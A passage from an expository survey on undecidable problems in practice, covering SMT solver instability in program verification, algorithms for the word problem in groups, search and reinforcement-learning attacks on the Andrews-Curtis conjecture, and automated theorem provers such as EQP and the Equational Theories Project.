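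Solvers that the developers did not use while writing the projects give a better idea of how hard the verification conditions are. Shah and colleagues set aside 4,086 Verus conditions until they had finished their own solver, Sundance. The solver cvc5 solved 95.3% of these conditions and Sundance solved 90.2%. Sundance has fewer than 14,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 for Z3, and uses only a simple form of pattern matching. Most verification conditions therefore seem to need no sophisticated reasoning once a programmer has supplied the invariants and the verifier has supplied the patterns. Simple methods can still fail badly when the formulas are very large. In one F\* project, where the typical condition took up 14 megabytes, Sundance solved 26% of the conditions and Z3 solved 97%.

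Amazon uses SMT solvers on a much larger scale. Its cloud customers write policies that state who may use which data, and a mistake can expose private files to everyone. According to Gacek, in *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control*, Amazon's tool Zelkova translates a policy into a formula about strings, regular expressions, bit vectors and integers, and then runs several solvers on it. A typical question is whether a policy allows public access, which requires an exact definition of "public". *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) includes the condition that the policy admits more than a certain number of internet addresses.

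cvc5 handles about one billion solver calls a day at Amazon, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*. This total covers policy analysis and newer uses, such as checking text against an organisation's rules. It is good evidence that solvers are fast and reliable enough for routine work, but weak evidence about undecidable problems, because checking these policies is decidable. *Block Public Access* (2020) notes that the policy problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is still hard in the worst case.

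### Proofs that break when someone renames a variable

Users of program verifiers complain more about proofs that break after changes that should not affect them than about conditions that no solver can prove. For example, a solver can fail on a condition it previously proved because a programmer renamed a variable or moved a function.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023), in *Mariposa*, measured how often this happens. They took 17,043 verification conditions from six finished projects and made 60 variants of each by reordering its statements, 60 by renaming its symbols, and 60 by changing the seed for Z3's random choices. None of these changes could affect whether a condition was true. They called a condition unstable if Z3 proved some variants but failed too often on others. By this standard, 2.6% of the conditions were unstable. The share was highest in Komodo, a security program written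 in Dafny, where 103 conditions (5.0%) were unstable and might fail after any edit. The true problem is probably worse, because the programmers had already repaired the most troublesome proofs before publishing their projects.

Undecidability does not explain these failures. Z3 proves some variants of every unstable condition, so a proof exists and Z3 can find it. Decidable problems can be unstable too. In their study of instability, Cebeci et al. examined a case involving only four 32-bit numbers, where Z3's solving time depended heavily on a number in a redundant statement. With a different setting, Z3 solved every version instantly.

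Using a decidable logic may still reduce instability. Another team rewrote parts of Komodo with a tool that produces only decidable conditions, and 0.5% of these were unstable, compared with 4.3% for the corresponding parts of the original. The two versions also differed in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. Raising the time limit from 60 to 150 seconds hardly changed the share of unstable conditions in the two projects Zhou and colleagues tested.

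In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) found that harder problems tend to be less stable. They ran Z3 and cvc5 on about 60,000 reordered formulas, mostly from other kinds of program analysis. For one group of hard formulas, they estimate that choosing the best order of statements could cut Z3's average time by up to 38%.

Researchers have tried several remedies for instability. One is to remove facts irrelevant to the goal, since a verifier usually sends thousands of them. Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*, attribute 78% of instability to irrelevant facts. Their filter reduced instability by 29% for Z3 and 41% for cvc5. Another remedy is to rewrite every formula into a standard form. In one test, this lowered instability by 20% in one set of conditions, raised it by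 76% in another, and raised it slightly overall.

Repairing individual conditions has worked better. In *Cazamariposas*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues compare the instances of quantified statements that Z3 creates in a successful variant with those in a failed one, and look for statements that it used far too often or not often enough. Their tool repaired 70% of 615 unstable conditions, and 87% of these repairs involved a single quantified statement. In one Verus proof, the instability came from the definition of an unrelated function in a different software package. The programmer had suspected instability and tried a standard remedy, which did not help. Hiding the definition from the solver made the proof stable.

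Cebeci and his co-authors suspect that most instability comes from ordinary engineering faults. They traced 11 unstable cases by hand and attributed six to bugs in Z3, two to unsuitable settings, and three to misunderstandings about how Z3 treats patterns. They did not choose the cases systematically, so the proportions may not hold in general.

Their later study of depth limits supports the idea with a larger test. Some solvers let verifiers assign a higher weight to statements that produce many new expressions, and count this weight as extra depth. Suppose one statement leads from f(0) to f(2) in a single step of weight 3, while another gets there in two steps of weight 1. The depth of f(2) is then 3 or 2, depending on which route the solver takes first. If the limit is 3 and the proof needs one more step of weight 1, it succeeds only if the solver takes the second route first.

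Cebeci and colleagues changed Z3 so that it keeps track of the shortest route. They tested the change on 5,500 variants of 55 conditions, most of them known to be unstable. The number of "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29, while timeouts fell only from 1,813 to 1,779. With the change, which is now part of Z3, the solver gives up too early less often, but it can still run out of time generating useless instances.

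## Deciding when two words name the same group element

The word problem for groups is also undecidable, even though it involves only equations between strings of letters and not the mix of numbers, arrays and quantifiers in the formulas that program verifiers produce.

A group is a collection of operations in which any two combine into another one and every operation has an inverse that undoes it. The six symmetries of an equilateral triangle form a group. Let r be a rotation by a third of a turn and s a flip. The word rsr then means "rotate, flip, rotate", and 1 means doing nothing. The letters obey three relations:

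rrr = 1, ss = 1, rsrs = 1

Words in r and s name all six symmetries, so r and s are called generators. Every other equation between such words follows from the three relations. The generators and relations together are called a presentation of the group. The word problem for a group is to decide whether two given words name the same element, or equivalently whether a given word equals 1.

The problem is semi-decidable, because a program can apply the relations in every possible way until one word turns into the other. Pyotr Novikov proved in 1955, and William Boone a few years later, that for some groups with finitely many generators and relations, no algorithm answers every instance. The proofs choose relations that imitate the steps of a Turing machine, so that a certain word equals 1 exactly when the machine halts. The hard part is ensuring that inverses, which allow steps to run backwards,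 don't create false equations. Sergei Adian and Michael Rabin soon showed that no algorithm can even tell from a presentation whether the group has more than one element.

### Completion

Applying relations in both directions leads to an endless search. In 1970, Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a method that turns each relation into a one-way rule, which replaces the longer word with the shorter one. If the words have the same length, the rule replaces the alphabetically later word with the earlier one. Applying the rules always ends, because a word can only be shortened finitely many times and there are only finitely many words of each length.

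For the triangle, the first rules are rrr → 1, ss → 1 and rsrs → 1. They are not yet enough. In the word rsrss, the third rule removes the first four letters and leaves s, while the second removes the last two and leaves rsr. Neither result can shrink further, although they name the same element. Completion repairs this by adding the rule rsr → s, and then looks for other words in which two rules overlap:

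| Word | One result | Other result | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| rsrss | s | rsr | rsr → s |
| rrrsr | sr | rrs | rrs → sr |
| rsrrr | srr | rs | srr → rs |
| ssrr | rr | srs | srs → rr |

The rule rsrs → 1 is no longer needed, since rsr → s turns rsrs into ss. In every remaining overlap of the other six rules, both results reduce to the same word, so completion stops. The rules shorten every word of three letters, which leaves only 1, r, s, rr, rs and sr, one word for each symmetry. To compare two words, we reduce both and check whether the results match. For instance, srsrrs reduces to rs whichever rule we apply first.

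The finished list of rules is a certificate for the whole group, because a simple program can check all the overlaps. But completion may go on adding rules forever, and this may be due to the choice of letters rather than the problem. For example, with the letters a and b, the single equation aba = bab and no inverses, the first rule is bab → aba. Its overlap with itself gives baaba → abaab, the next overlap gives baaaba → abaabb, and each new rule leads to another with one more a in the middle. If we introduce a third letter c as an abbreviation for ab, completion ends with four rules: ab → c, ca → bc, bcb → cc and ccb → acc.

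An unfinished list of rules can still prove that two words are equal, if they reduce to the same form, but it can't show that two words differ. If completion handles every overlap between rules at some point, it eventually proves every true equation. Theorem provers use completion for many other kinds of equations, and the compiler for the Swift programming language uses it too.

### Coset enumeration

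In 1936, J. A. Todd and H. S. M. Coxeter devised a method that constructs the group as a table. It starts with a subgroup H, a smaller group inside the group, such as the one containing only 1 and s. Multiplying all members of H on the right by the same element gives a set called a coset, and the cosets divide the group into parts of equal size.

1. Coset 1 is H itself, and multiplying it by s leaves it unchanged.
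2. We call the result of multiplying coset 1 by r coset 2, and the result of multiplying again coset 3. Since rrr = 1, a third multiplication leads back to coset 1.
3. The relation rsrs = 1 must lead from coset 1 back to coset 1. The first r leads to coset 2. The last s must start from coset 1, and the r before it must start from coset 3. So the s in between leads from coset 2 to coset 3, and because ss = 1, it also leads from 3 to 2.

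| Coset | Times r | Times s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |

The table has no gaps and the relations hold from every row, so there are three cosets. H has at most two elements, and it has exactly two because s swaps cosets 2 and 3 and so is not the identity. The group therefore has 3 × 2 = 6 elements.

During coset enumeration, a program may at first give the same coset several names, then merge them when a relation implies that they refer to the same coset. If the number of cosets is finite, the enumeration eventually stops, and the completed table is a proof of the result. No algorithm can compute a limit on the running time in advance, since such a limit would make it possible to decide whether a presentation defines the group with one element. If the number of cosets is infinite, the table grows forever, and the user cannot tell whether the enumeration will never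 finish or only needs more memory.

Coset enumeration takes much less work with a well-chosen subgroup. The Lyons group has about 5.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> elements, but one of its subgroups has only 8,835,156 cosets, and a table of that size fits in an ordinary computer's memory. The algebra systems GAP (free) and Magma (commercial) both include coset enumeration.

### Dehn's algorithm and automatic groups

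Coset enumeration cannot list the elements of an infinite group, but a method that Max Dehn invented for surfaces in the 1910s is fast for many of them. The group of loops on a surface with two holes has generators a, b, c and d and a single relation. With capital letters for inverses, it is

abABcdCD = 1.

The left side has eight letters, which we write around a circle. If a word contains more than half of the circle, read from any starting point and in either direction, we can replace that part with a shorter one. For example, abABc equals dcD. Each replacement shortens the word, so the process stops after at most as many steps as the word has letters. Dehn proved that a word equals 1 exactly when this process, together with cancelling pairs such as aA, leaves nothing. The word abAB contains only half of the circle, so it cannot be shortened and does not equal 1. Therefore ab and ba are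 different elements.

A presentation for which this algorithm works is called a Dehn presentation. According to *An Introduction to Geometric Group Theory* (2024), the groups that have one are exactly the hyperbolic groups, which Mikhail Gromov defined by their geometry. *Embedding hyperbolic groups into finitely presented infinite simple groups* (2023) notes that the algorithm takes linear time, so doubling the word's length roughly doubles the running time.

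Dehn's algorithm fails for the group with generators a and b and the relation abAB = 1, in which the order of letters doesn't matter. The word with ten a's, ten b's, ten A's and ten B's equals 1, but the algorithm gets stuck because the word never contains three consecutive letters of the relation. Reaching the empty word proves that a word equals 1 under any presentation, but the presentation must be a Dehn presentation for getting stuck to prove that it doesn't. A program can confirm that a group is hyperbolic, but no program can recognise every group that isn't hyperbolic.

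Automatic groups include all hyperbolic groups. Each has a finite automaton that recognises a set of standard words, with at least one word for every element. Other automata check whether two standard words name elements that differ by a single generator. Epstein and Holt, in *Computation in word-hyperbolic groups*, note that the usual way to bring a word into standard form takes quadratic time.

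Derek Holt's program KBMAG searches for such automata. It runs completion for a while, guesses the automata from the rules found so far, and then checks that they are consistent with the group's relations. If they pass, they solve the word problem, even though completion would have run forever. If they fail, KBMAG continues completion and guesses again, possibly without end. The guesses need no justification because passing the check proves the automata correct, as in the busy beaver proof.

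Memory is often the limit in practice. Epstein and Holt also wrote an experimental program that measures how hyperbolic a group is. It used a great deal of memory on all but the simplest examples, though it succeeded on surface groups and on the von Dyck groups, which describe rotations of triangular patterns. A general argument can cover infinitely many groups at once. *Polynomial-time proofs that groups are hyperbolic* (2019) cites a proof that the Fibonacci groups F(2, n) are hyperbolic for every odd n of at least 11. These groups have n generators in circular order, and the product of any two consecutive generators equals the next.

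### One relation, or many random ones

Wilhelm Magnus proved in 1932 that the word problem is decidable for every group with a single relation. *Three articles on one-relator groups by Wilhelm Magnus* (2025) explains that the proof breaks the group down into groups with a shorter relation. For example, suppose the relation is taT = aa, where T is the inverse of t. Writing a<sub>0</sub> for a and a<sub>1</sub> for taT turns it into a<sub>1</sub> = a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>0</sub>, which has three letters instead of five. Repeating such steps leads to a relation so short that the solution to the word problem is obvious.

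To get back from the shorter relation to the original one, Magnus needed his *Freiheitssatz* ("freedom theorem") of 1930. By this theorem, if a relation contains some generator and can't be shortened by cancellation, including between its two ends, then the other generators satisfy no relation among themselves. This guarantees that the pieces fit together without creating unexpected equations.

Nobody knows whether the theorem extends to two relations, a case *The B. B. Newman Spelling Theorem* (2020) lists as open. The problem is undecidable for some groups with enough relations, but the smallest number of relations for which this happens is unknown.

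A different kind of theorem concerns typical groups. In a model of Gromov's that *Round Trees and Conformal Dimension in Random Groups* (2022) defines, we fix m generators and a density d between 0 and 1. We then choose about (2m − 1)<sup>dℓ</sup> random words of length ℓ that contain no cancelling neighbours, even between their ends, and set them all equal to 1. As ℓ grows, the probability of the following outcomes approaches 1, as Duchin, Jankiewicz and colleagues (2014), in *A sharper threshold for random groups at density one-half*, recount:

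- If d is below 1/2, the group is infinite and hyperbolic.
- If d is above 1/2, the group has only one or two elements.

The second result is related to the birthday paradox. There are about (2m − 1)<sup>ℓ</sup> words to choose from, and above density 1/2 the sample exceeds the square root of that number, so some pairs of sampled words differ only in their first letter. If such a pair is aw and bw, then aw = 1 and bw = 1 together give a = b. With enough such pairs, all generators and their inverses are equal, and the group has at most two elements.

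When a group's relations are chosen at random from the possible words of a given length, the density is the power to which the number of possible words is raised to give the number of relations. With two generators and words of length 20, a density of 0.4 means 6,561 relations out of roughly 3.5 billion possible words. As the word length grows, the group is almost certain to be infinite and hyperbolic if the density is below 1/2, and to have at most two elements if it is above 1/2. The word problem is decidable in both cases. At density 1/2 itself, Duchin and colleagues show that either outcome can be typical, depending on exactly how the number of relations grows with word length.

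*Sharp phase transition theorems for hyperbolicity of random groups* traces this research to Gromov's claim that "almost every group is hyperbolic". The theory of generic-case complexity studies typical instances more generally. But the theorems about random groups describe what happens as randomly chosen relations become very long. Groups that arise in mathematics tend to have short, patterned relations, so the theorems are weak evidence about them.

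### Simplifying presentations of the trivial group

Some presentations look complicated although their group has only one element. Selman Akbulut and Robion Kirby proposed a famous family, AK(n):

x<sup>n</sup> = y<sup>n+1</sup>, xyx = yxy

The second relation means that (xy)x(xy)<sup>−1</sup> = y, and therefore that (xy)x<sup>n</sup>(xy)<sup>−1</sup> = y<sup>n</sup>. If we replace x<sup>n</sup> with y<sup>n+1</sup>, the left side simplifies to xy<sup>n+1</sup>x<sup>−1</sup>, which equals xx<sup>n</sup>x<sup>−1</sup> = x<sup>n</sup> = y<sup>n+1</sup>. So y<sup>n</sup> = y<sup>n+1</sup>, which gives y = 1, and then the second relation gives x = 1.

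James Andrews and Morton Curtis asked in 1965 whether a much stricter procedure always works. It starts with a balanced presentation, which has as many relators (relations written as words equal to 1) as generators. It allows three moves: inverting a relator, multiplying one relator by another, and replacing a relator r with grg<sup>−1</sup>, where g is a generator or its inverse. Andrews and Curtis conjectured that these moves can turn every balanced presentation of the trivial group into the one with relators x and y (or the corresponding list for more generators). The short proof for AK(n) doesn't settle this, because it keeps reusing an original relation, whereas each move overwrites a relator.

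A sequence of moves to the trivial presentation, called a trivialization, is easy to check. *Balanced presentations of the trivial group on two generators* proves that one exists whenever there are two generators and the relators have at most 12 letters in total. At 13 letters, George Havas and Colin Ramsay showed that every presentation either has a trivialization or is equivalent under the moves to AK(3). It is unknown whether AK(3) has one.

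Shehper, Medina-Mardones and colleagues (2024), in *What makes math problems hard for reinforcement learning*, tested search programs on 1,190 presentations from another family, due to Charles Miller and Paul Schupp:

x<sup>−1</sup>y<sup>n</sup>x = y<sup>n+1</sup>, x = w

Here n is at most 7, and w is a word of at most seven letters in which x and its inverse occur equally often. Breadth-first search, which tries all short sequences of moves before longer ones, solved 278 presentations. Greedy search, which always continues from the shortest presentation found so far, solved 533. Each search examined up to a million presentations per problem.

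They then trained neural networks by reinforcement learning to choose the next move. A network received 1,000 points for reaching the trivial presentation and lost up to 10 points for every other step. With a limit of 200 moves per attempt, the best network solved 431 presentations, all of which greedy search had also solved. When the limit was raised in stages from 200 to 1,200 during training, a network solved two presentations that greedy search had not. Without superfluous moves, those solutions were 195 and 381 moves long.

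*The Two-Hump Problem* (Fagan, Tarquini and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with larger steps, called substitutions. A substitution cuts the two relators, each treated as a ring, at chosen points and inserts one into the other so that at least one pair of letters cancels. This has the same effect as several moves.

| Method | Solved, of 1,190 |
|---|---|
| Earlier learned agent, single moves | 457 |
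| Learned agent, substitutions | 591 |
| Learned agent, substitutions and extra training problems | 610 |
| Greedy search, single moves | 533 |
| Greedy search, substitutions | 640 |

With substitutions, greedy search needed only 614 presentations per problem to match its earlier result with a million. The learned agent, which used a network designed for pairs of rings, found shorter solutions than greedy search on hard problems but never solved a problem that greedy search could not.

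Greedy search gained little from more computing time. It solved 604 problems within 10,000 examined presentations, 36 more within a million, and no more within ten million. The 550 unsolved problems fall into 261 sets whose members are equivalent under the moves. Fagan and colleagues also listed 213,946 presentations with at most 19 letters and solved 125,192 of them. They conclude that further progress will require learned methods. Their results suggest that faster classical search alone won't be enough, but the largest gain so far came from choosing a better kind of step, which helped greedy search as much as it helped the networks.

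General arguments have sometimes replaced long computer searches. *Automated theorem proving reveals a lengthy Andrews–Curtis trivialization* (2025) reports an 8,634-move solution for a Miller–Schupp presentation with n = 9, which the theorem prover Prover9 took about 74 days and more than 56 gigabytes of memory to find. Shehper and colleagues solved the corresponding presentation for every n in a few lines. Its second relation can be rewritten as y<sup>−1</sup>xy = x<sup>2</sup>, so exchanging the names x and y turns the presentation into one with n = 1.

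For n = 1, the first relation is yx = xy<sup>2</sup>. This lets every x in w move left and every inverse of x move right, until the second relation becomes x = y<sup>b</sup> for some number b. Substituting this into the first relation gives y = y<sup>2</sup>, so y = 1. They looked for this proof after noticing that greedy search had solved all their examples with n = 1.

A correct search can still support a wrong conclusion if it relies on an error elsewhere. In August 2024, Shehper and colleagues announced that AK(3) has a trivialization under the stable version of the rules, which also allows adding or removing a generator together with a relator that sets it to 1. They had connected AK(3) to a presentation that a 2002 paper described as stably trivial. *Stable Andrews-Curtis trivialization of AK(3) revisited. A case study using automated deduction* (2025) reports the claim as established.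 But in a revised version of their paper, Shehper and colleagues pointed out a misprint in the 2002 paper that undermines the claim. *The stable Andrews-Curtis conjecture and thickenable presentations of the trivial group* (2026) still counts AK(3) as a potential counterexample to the stable conjecture.

Published lists of moves avoid part of this problem. Greedy search with single moves had failed on six of the Miller–Schupp presentations with 14 letters. Shehper and his co-authors stated that four of the six are equivalent to AK(3), but didn't give the moves. Carreras, an independent researcher working with AI systems, gave the moves for two of the four in *Machine-checkable equivalence certificates at the length-14 Andrews-Curtis frontier* (2026), and wrote a small program that checks each list in less than a second. For the other two, he searched 13.5 million presentations and found that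 any chain of substitutions leading to AK(3) must pass through a presentation with at least 27 letters. Chains that also use other moves might avoid presentations that long.

General-purpose provers did badly on the same kind of task. Carreras gave Prover9 two hours to rediscover a known 167-move solution, and it failed. *AI-Driven Mathematical Discovery for the Andrews–Curtis Conjecture* found that language models trained to prove theorems also failed on such problems, even when they did well on competition mathematics.

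AK(3) is still unsolved. *Fake surfaces for some potential Andrews-Curtis counterexamples* (2026) calls the conjecture "wide open, likely to be false". The failed searches are only weak evidence that it is false. Martin Bridson and Boris Lishak proved that some presentations have trivializations, but only extremely long ones. The minimum number of moves for these presentations grows so fast with length that its formula already gives 65,536 at 13 letters. AK(3) is not one of them, but if its shortest trivialization were that long, these searches would not have come close to finding it.

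## Theorem provers that settled open conjectures

Prover9, which took about 74 days on one presentation of the trivial group, is a general-purpose program that searches for proofs in first-order logic. This is a formal language with symbols for functions and relations and the words "for every", "there is", "and", "or" and "not". A formula is valid if it is true whatever its function and relation symbols stand for. In 1936, Church and Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide which formulas are valid.

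Validity is still semi-decidable, because Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every valid formula has a finite proof in a fixed system of rules. A search through all possible proofs will eventually find one if the formula is valid, but will never stop if it is not.

### A proof by resolution

Instead of going through all possible proofs, provers derive consequences. They add the opposite of the conjecture to the assumptions and look for a contradiction. Suppose that a relation R is symmetric and transitive, and that every element is related to at least one element. We want to prove that every element is related to itself. The prover works with clauses, as a SAT solver does, but here they contain variables that can stand for any element:

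1. not R(x, y), or R(y, x)
2. not R(x, y), or not R(y, z), or R(x, z)
3. R(x, f(x))
4. not R(c, c)

In clause 3, f(x) names some element to which x is related. Clause 4 is the negation of the conjecture, where c names an exception.

J. Alan Robinson published the resolution rule in 1965. It takes two clauses, one with a statement and the other with its negation, and chooses values for the variables that make the two match. The statement cannot be both true and false, so at least one of the remaining parts must be true, and these parts form a new clause. Four steps are enough here:

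5. not R(c, y), or not R(y, c) (from 2 and 4, with x = z = c)
6. not R(f(c), c) (from 3 and 5, with y = f(c))
7. not R(c, f(c)) (from 1 and 6)
8. a contradiction (from 3 and 7)

Clause 5 holds for every y. The prover fixes y only in the next step, when clause 3 supplies a useful value, so it does not have to try c, f(c), f(f(c)) and so on one by one. Resolution, together with a rule that merges matching parts of the same clause, eventually exposes every contradiction, as long as the prover does not postpone any clause forever.

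If we now drop clause 1 and ask only whether some element is related to itself, the denial becomes "not R(x, x)" for every x. This time the clauses don't lead to a contradiction, because the whole numbers satisfy all of them when R(x, y) means "x is less than y" and f(x) is x + 1. The prover can derive R(x, f(f(x))), then R(x, f(f(f(x)))), and so on without end.

### Equations and the choice of the next clause

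Resolution copes badly with equations, since the general rules of equality match almost everything. Modern provers such as Vampire use superposition, which replaces equals with equals inside larger expressions. As in completion, it avoids replacing a simpler expression with a more complicated one. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, print a short example that Vampire found. The symbol ◇ stands for an arbitrary operation, and the assumption is that the following law holds for all elements:

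y ◇ ((z ◇ w) ◇ (y ◇ x)) = x

The conjecture is that y ◇ (z ◇ (y ◇ x)) = x also holds. It has a single letter z where the law has the product z ◇ w. The left side of the law is a product that equals x, and x can be any element, so every element is a product. Vampire matches z ◇ w with the whole left side of a second copy of the law and replaces it with the right side of that copy. This gives y ◇ (v ◇ (y ◇ x)) = x for an arbitrary v, which is the conjecture.

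A prover also deletes or simplifies redundant clauses. After deriving "not R(f(c), c)", it can delete any longer clause that contains it, because the short clause implies the longer one. It can also use the equation x + 0 = x to shorten every clause that contains "+ 0". These steps don't prevent the prover from finding a proof, provided it follows certain rules about the order of expressions.

Even so, the number of clauses usually explodes. A typical prover keeps a list of used clauses and a list of waiting ones. It picks a waiting clause, combines it with all the used ones, and adds the results to the waiting list. Every pick may add hundreds of clauses, and perhaps none of them belongs to the proof. Many provers prefer short clauses but take the oldest one every few rounds, so that none waits forever. This guarantees that the prover eventually finds a proof if one exists, but the time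 it takes can vary enormously with the order of the picks.

Bolan and colleagues report that Prover9 originally took several hours to prove that, under a certain law, multiplying two different elements on the right by the same element always gives different results. A tighter limit on clause length and an abbreviation for x ◇ x, which shortened the useful clauses, reduced the time to 0.2 seconds. Vampire took 3 seconds, after its developers had made several attempts to find settings that worked. A length limit makes the search incomplete, since it may exclude every proof. The order in which the user lists the assumptions can also determine whether a prover succeeds.

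### Finite model finders

A finite model finder is a program that may be able to refute a false conjecture by finding a small structure in which the assumptions hold and the conjecture fails. For an operation on n elements, it fills in a multiplication table with n<sup>2</sup> entries. There are about 4.3 billion possible tables for four elements and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> for five, so a good finder fills in one entry at a time and backtracks as soon as the assumptions fail. The finished table is a counterexample that anyone can check.

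Running a prover and a model finder side by side settles every conjecture that is either valid or has a finite counterexample. Neither program can settle the conjecture that if a relation is transitive and relates every x to f(x), then some element is related to itself. In a finite set, the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)), ... must return to an earlier element, and transitivity then relates that element to itself. All counterexamples are therefore infinite.

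Model finders benefit greatly from hints. Bolan and colleagues describe a search with the finder Mace4 for a table that satisfies

x = (y ◇ y) ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x))

but violates another law. With only these two requirements, Mace4 had not finished with tables of 11 elements after 7 hours. By the law, multiplying by a square y ◇ y on the left can produce every element. In a finite table, it must then produce each element exactly once. When they added this fact, the search through size 11 took less than 5 minutes, and a further consequence of the law cut it to under a second. The smallest counterexamples turned out to have 15 elements. Before they knew these tricks, the participants had built one with 232 elements by theoretical means.

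### The Robbins conjecture

The most famous success of a general prover concerns Boolean algebra, the algebra of "or", "and" and "not". In 1933, Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all its laws. If + means "or" and n means "not", two of them say that the order and grouping of a sum do not matter. The third is

n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins soon conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace it:

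n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

The Robbins equation holds in Boolean algebra. The term n(x + y) is true when x and y are both false, and n(x + n(y)) is true when x is false and y is true. Their sum is therefore true exactly when x is false, and the outer n negates it to give x. The hard part is the reverse, deriving Huntington's equation from Robbins's.

The assumptions do not include the law of double negation, n(n(x)) = x. If they did, Huntington's equation would follow easily from the Robbins equation. We could replace x with n(x) in the Robbins equation, apply n to both sides, and cancel the double n's.

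Neither Robbins nor Huntington found a proof. Alfred Tarski worked on the problem and gave it to graduate students and visiting mathematicians, according to Hurd, in *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture*. In 1979, Steve Winker heard of it from his advisor, as McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, recounts. Larry Wos, a pioneer of automated reasoning, suggested looking for extra conditions that would make the conjecture true. Winker found a series of them, each weaker than the one before:

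- There is an element C with C + C = C.
- There are elements C and D with C + D = C.
- There are elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C).

Steve Winker proved by hand, using ideas from prover searches, that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it contains elements C and D with C + D = C, or with n(C + D) = n(C), where n is negation. An element C with C + C = C is therefore also sufficient, and every finite Robbins algebra has one, because the sums C, C + C, C + C + C, ... must eventually repeat, and one of the repeating sums stays the same when added to itself. Every finite Robbins algebra is therefore Boolean, so no finite model finder could have refuted the conjecture that all Robbins algebras are Boolean.

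William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory wrote EQP, a prover for equations. It treats sums that differ only in order or grouping, such as x + y and y + x, as the same expression, so it wastes no steps on rearranging. But two equations can then match in an enormous number of ways. McCune had EQP consider only the simplest matches, which could have excluded every proof. In some cases, this restriction reduced the number of consequences of a pair of equations from millions to tens, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*.

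In 1996, McCune ran fourteen searches with EQP, each lasting several days, with different limits on the length of equations and different ways of choosing the next one. On 10 October, after about 8 days and with 30 megabytes of memory, one search derived a contradiction from the Robbins equation and the assumption that n(x + y) never equals n(x). This proved Winker's third condition, and Winker's earlier work supplied the rest of the proof. EQP's proof had only about 15 steps, so the program spent nearly all of the 8 days on equations that the proof did not use.

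EQP could not yet write out its proofs in full detail, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter, another of his provers, to a version that a very simple program could check. Grabowski later formalised the result in the proof assistant Mizar (*Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, 2001). In later searches, EQP derived Huntington's equation without Winker's lemmas. Mathematicians have studied these proofs carefully but learned little about why the theorem is true. By 2000, every known proof was still based on EQP's.

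### 22 million implications

Whereas the Robbins conjecture was a single question chosen for its difficulty, the Equational Theories Project, which the mathematician Terence Tao launched in September 2024, worked through a whole class of questions. Its participants took all 4,694 laws that use an operation ◇ at most four times, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x, and asked whether each one implies each of the others. This makes 22,028,942 questions. The same problem for laws of any length is undecidable.

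More than fifty people contributed proofs, and the proof assistant Lean checked them. They completed the list in April 2025. The numbers below, from Bolan and colleagues or calculated from theirs, include the 4,694 trivial cases:

| Result | Implications |
|---|---|
| True because the first law allows only one element | 7,022,224 |
| True for other reasons | 1,156,055 |
| False, with a counterexample of at most four elements | 13,632,566 |
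| False, with only larger counterexamples | 222,791 |

Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 force all elements to be equal and therefore imply every other law. A simple rule is often enough to recognise them. In x = y ◇ z, for instance, the left side can be any element while the right side stays the same, so there can be only one element. The law x = (y ◇ x) ◇ ((x ◇ z) ◇ z) also allows only one element, but this is far from obvious, and people found all the known proofs with the help of computers.

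Most of the other true implications follow from one another. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing every product in two laws does not change whether one implies the other. Only 10,657 implications needed direct proofs, and provers could find them all. With its standard settings, Prover9 takes at most about a second to prove everything a given law implies, except for two laws and their mirror images, which take somewhat longer.

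The false implications required more variety. A search through all tables with up to four elements took 165 hours of processor time, and 524 of these tables refuted over 98% of the false implications. For larger counterexamples, simple formulas often worked. Consider whether

x = y ◇ (((x ◇ y) ◇ x) ◇ y)

implies x ◇ x = x. Let x ◇ y be the remainder of x + 7y after division by 11. The right side of the law then works out as 56x + 22y, which leaves the same remainder as x, so the law holds. But x ◇ x is 8x, which differs from x unless x is 0.

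At least 820 of the false implications hold in every finite structure, so a finite model finder can never refute them. One of these has the assumption

x = y ◇ ((y ◇ (x ◇ z)) ◇ z)

and the conclusion x = (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)) ◇ x. A counterexample on the integers sets x ◇ y to 2x minus half of y, with the half rounded down. The assumption always holds, but for x = 1 the right side of the conclusion is 0.

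Disproving about two dozen of the false implications required a delicate construction for each. Participants often built an infinite table entry by entry, following rules that kept later entries from violating the assumed law. Provers helped them choose extra properties to make the construction easier. Participants dropped a proposed property if a prover could derive the unwanted conclusion from it and the law, and they took a long search that found no such derivation as a sign that the property was safe. The hardest case took several months, and its proof fills more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

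The project also asked which implications hold in all finite structures. One of these questions and its mirror image were still open in December 2025. The law x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) does not imply x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x in general, but nobody knows whether it does in finite structures. Participants obtained several "proofs" that it does, but they had misplaced the quantifiers, so the prover had correctly proved a different statement.

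### Twenty years of work on loops

Mathematicians have used provers most persistently in the theory of loops. A loop is like a group, except that (xy)z and x(yz) may differ. *Every diassociative A-loop is Moufang* (Kinyon, Kunen and Phillips, 2000) settled a question that had been open since 1956. The prover Otter had found a proof that *Ken Kunen* (2011) describes as "quite ugly".

A more ambitious project concerns AIM loops. The inner mappings of a loop are certain rearrangements of its elements, which measure how far it departs from the laws xy = yx and (xy)z = x(yz). In an AIM loop, the order in which we apply inner mappings makes no difference. (The name stands for "abelian inner mappings".)

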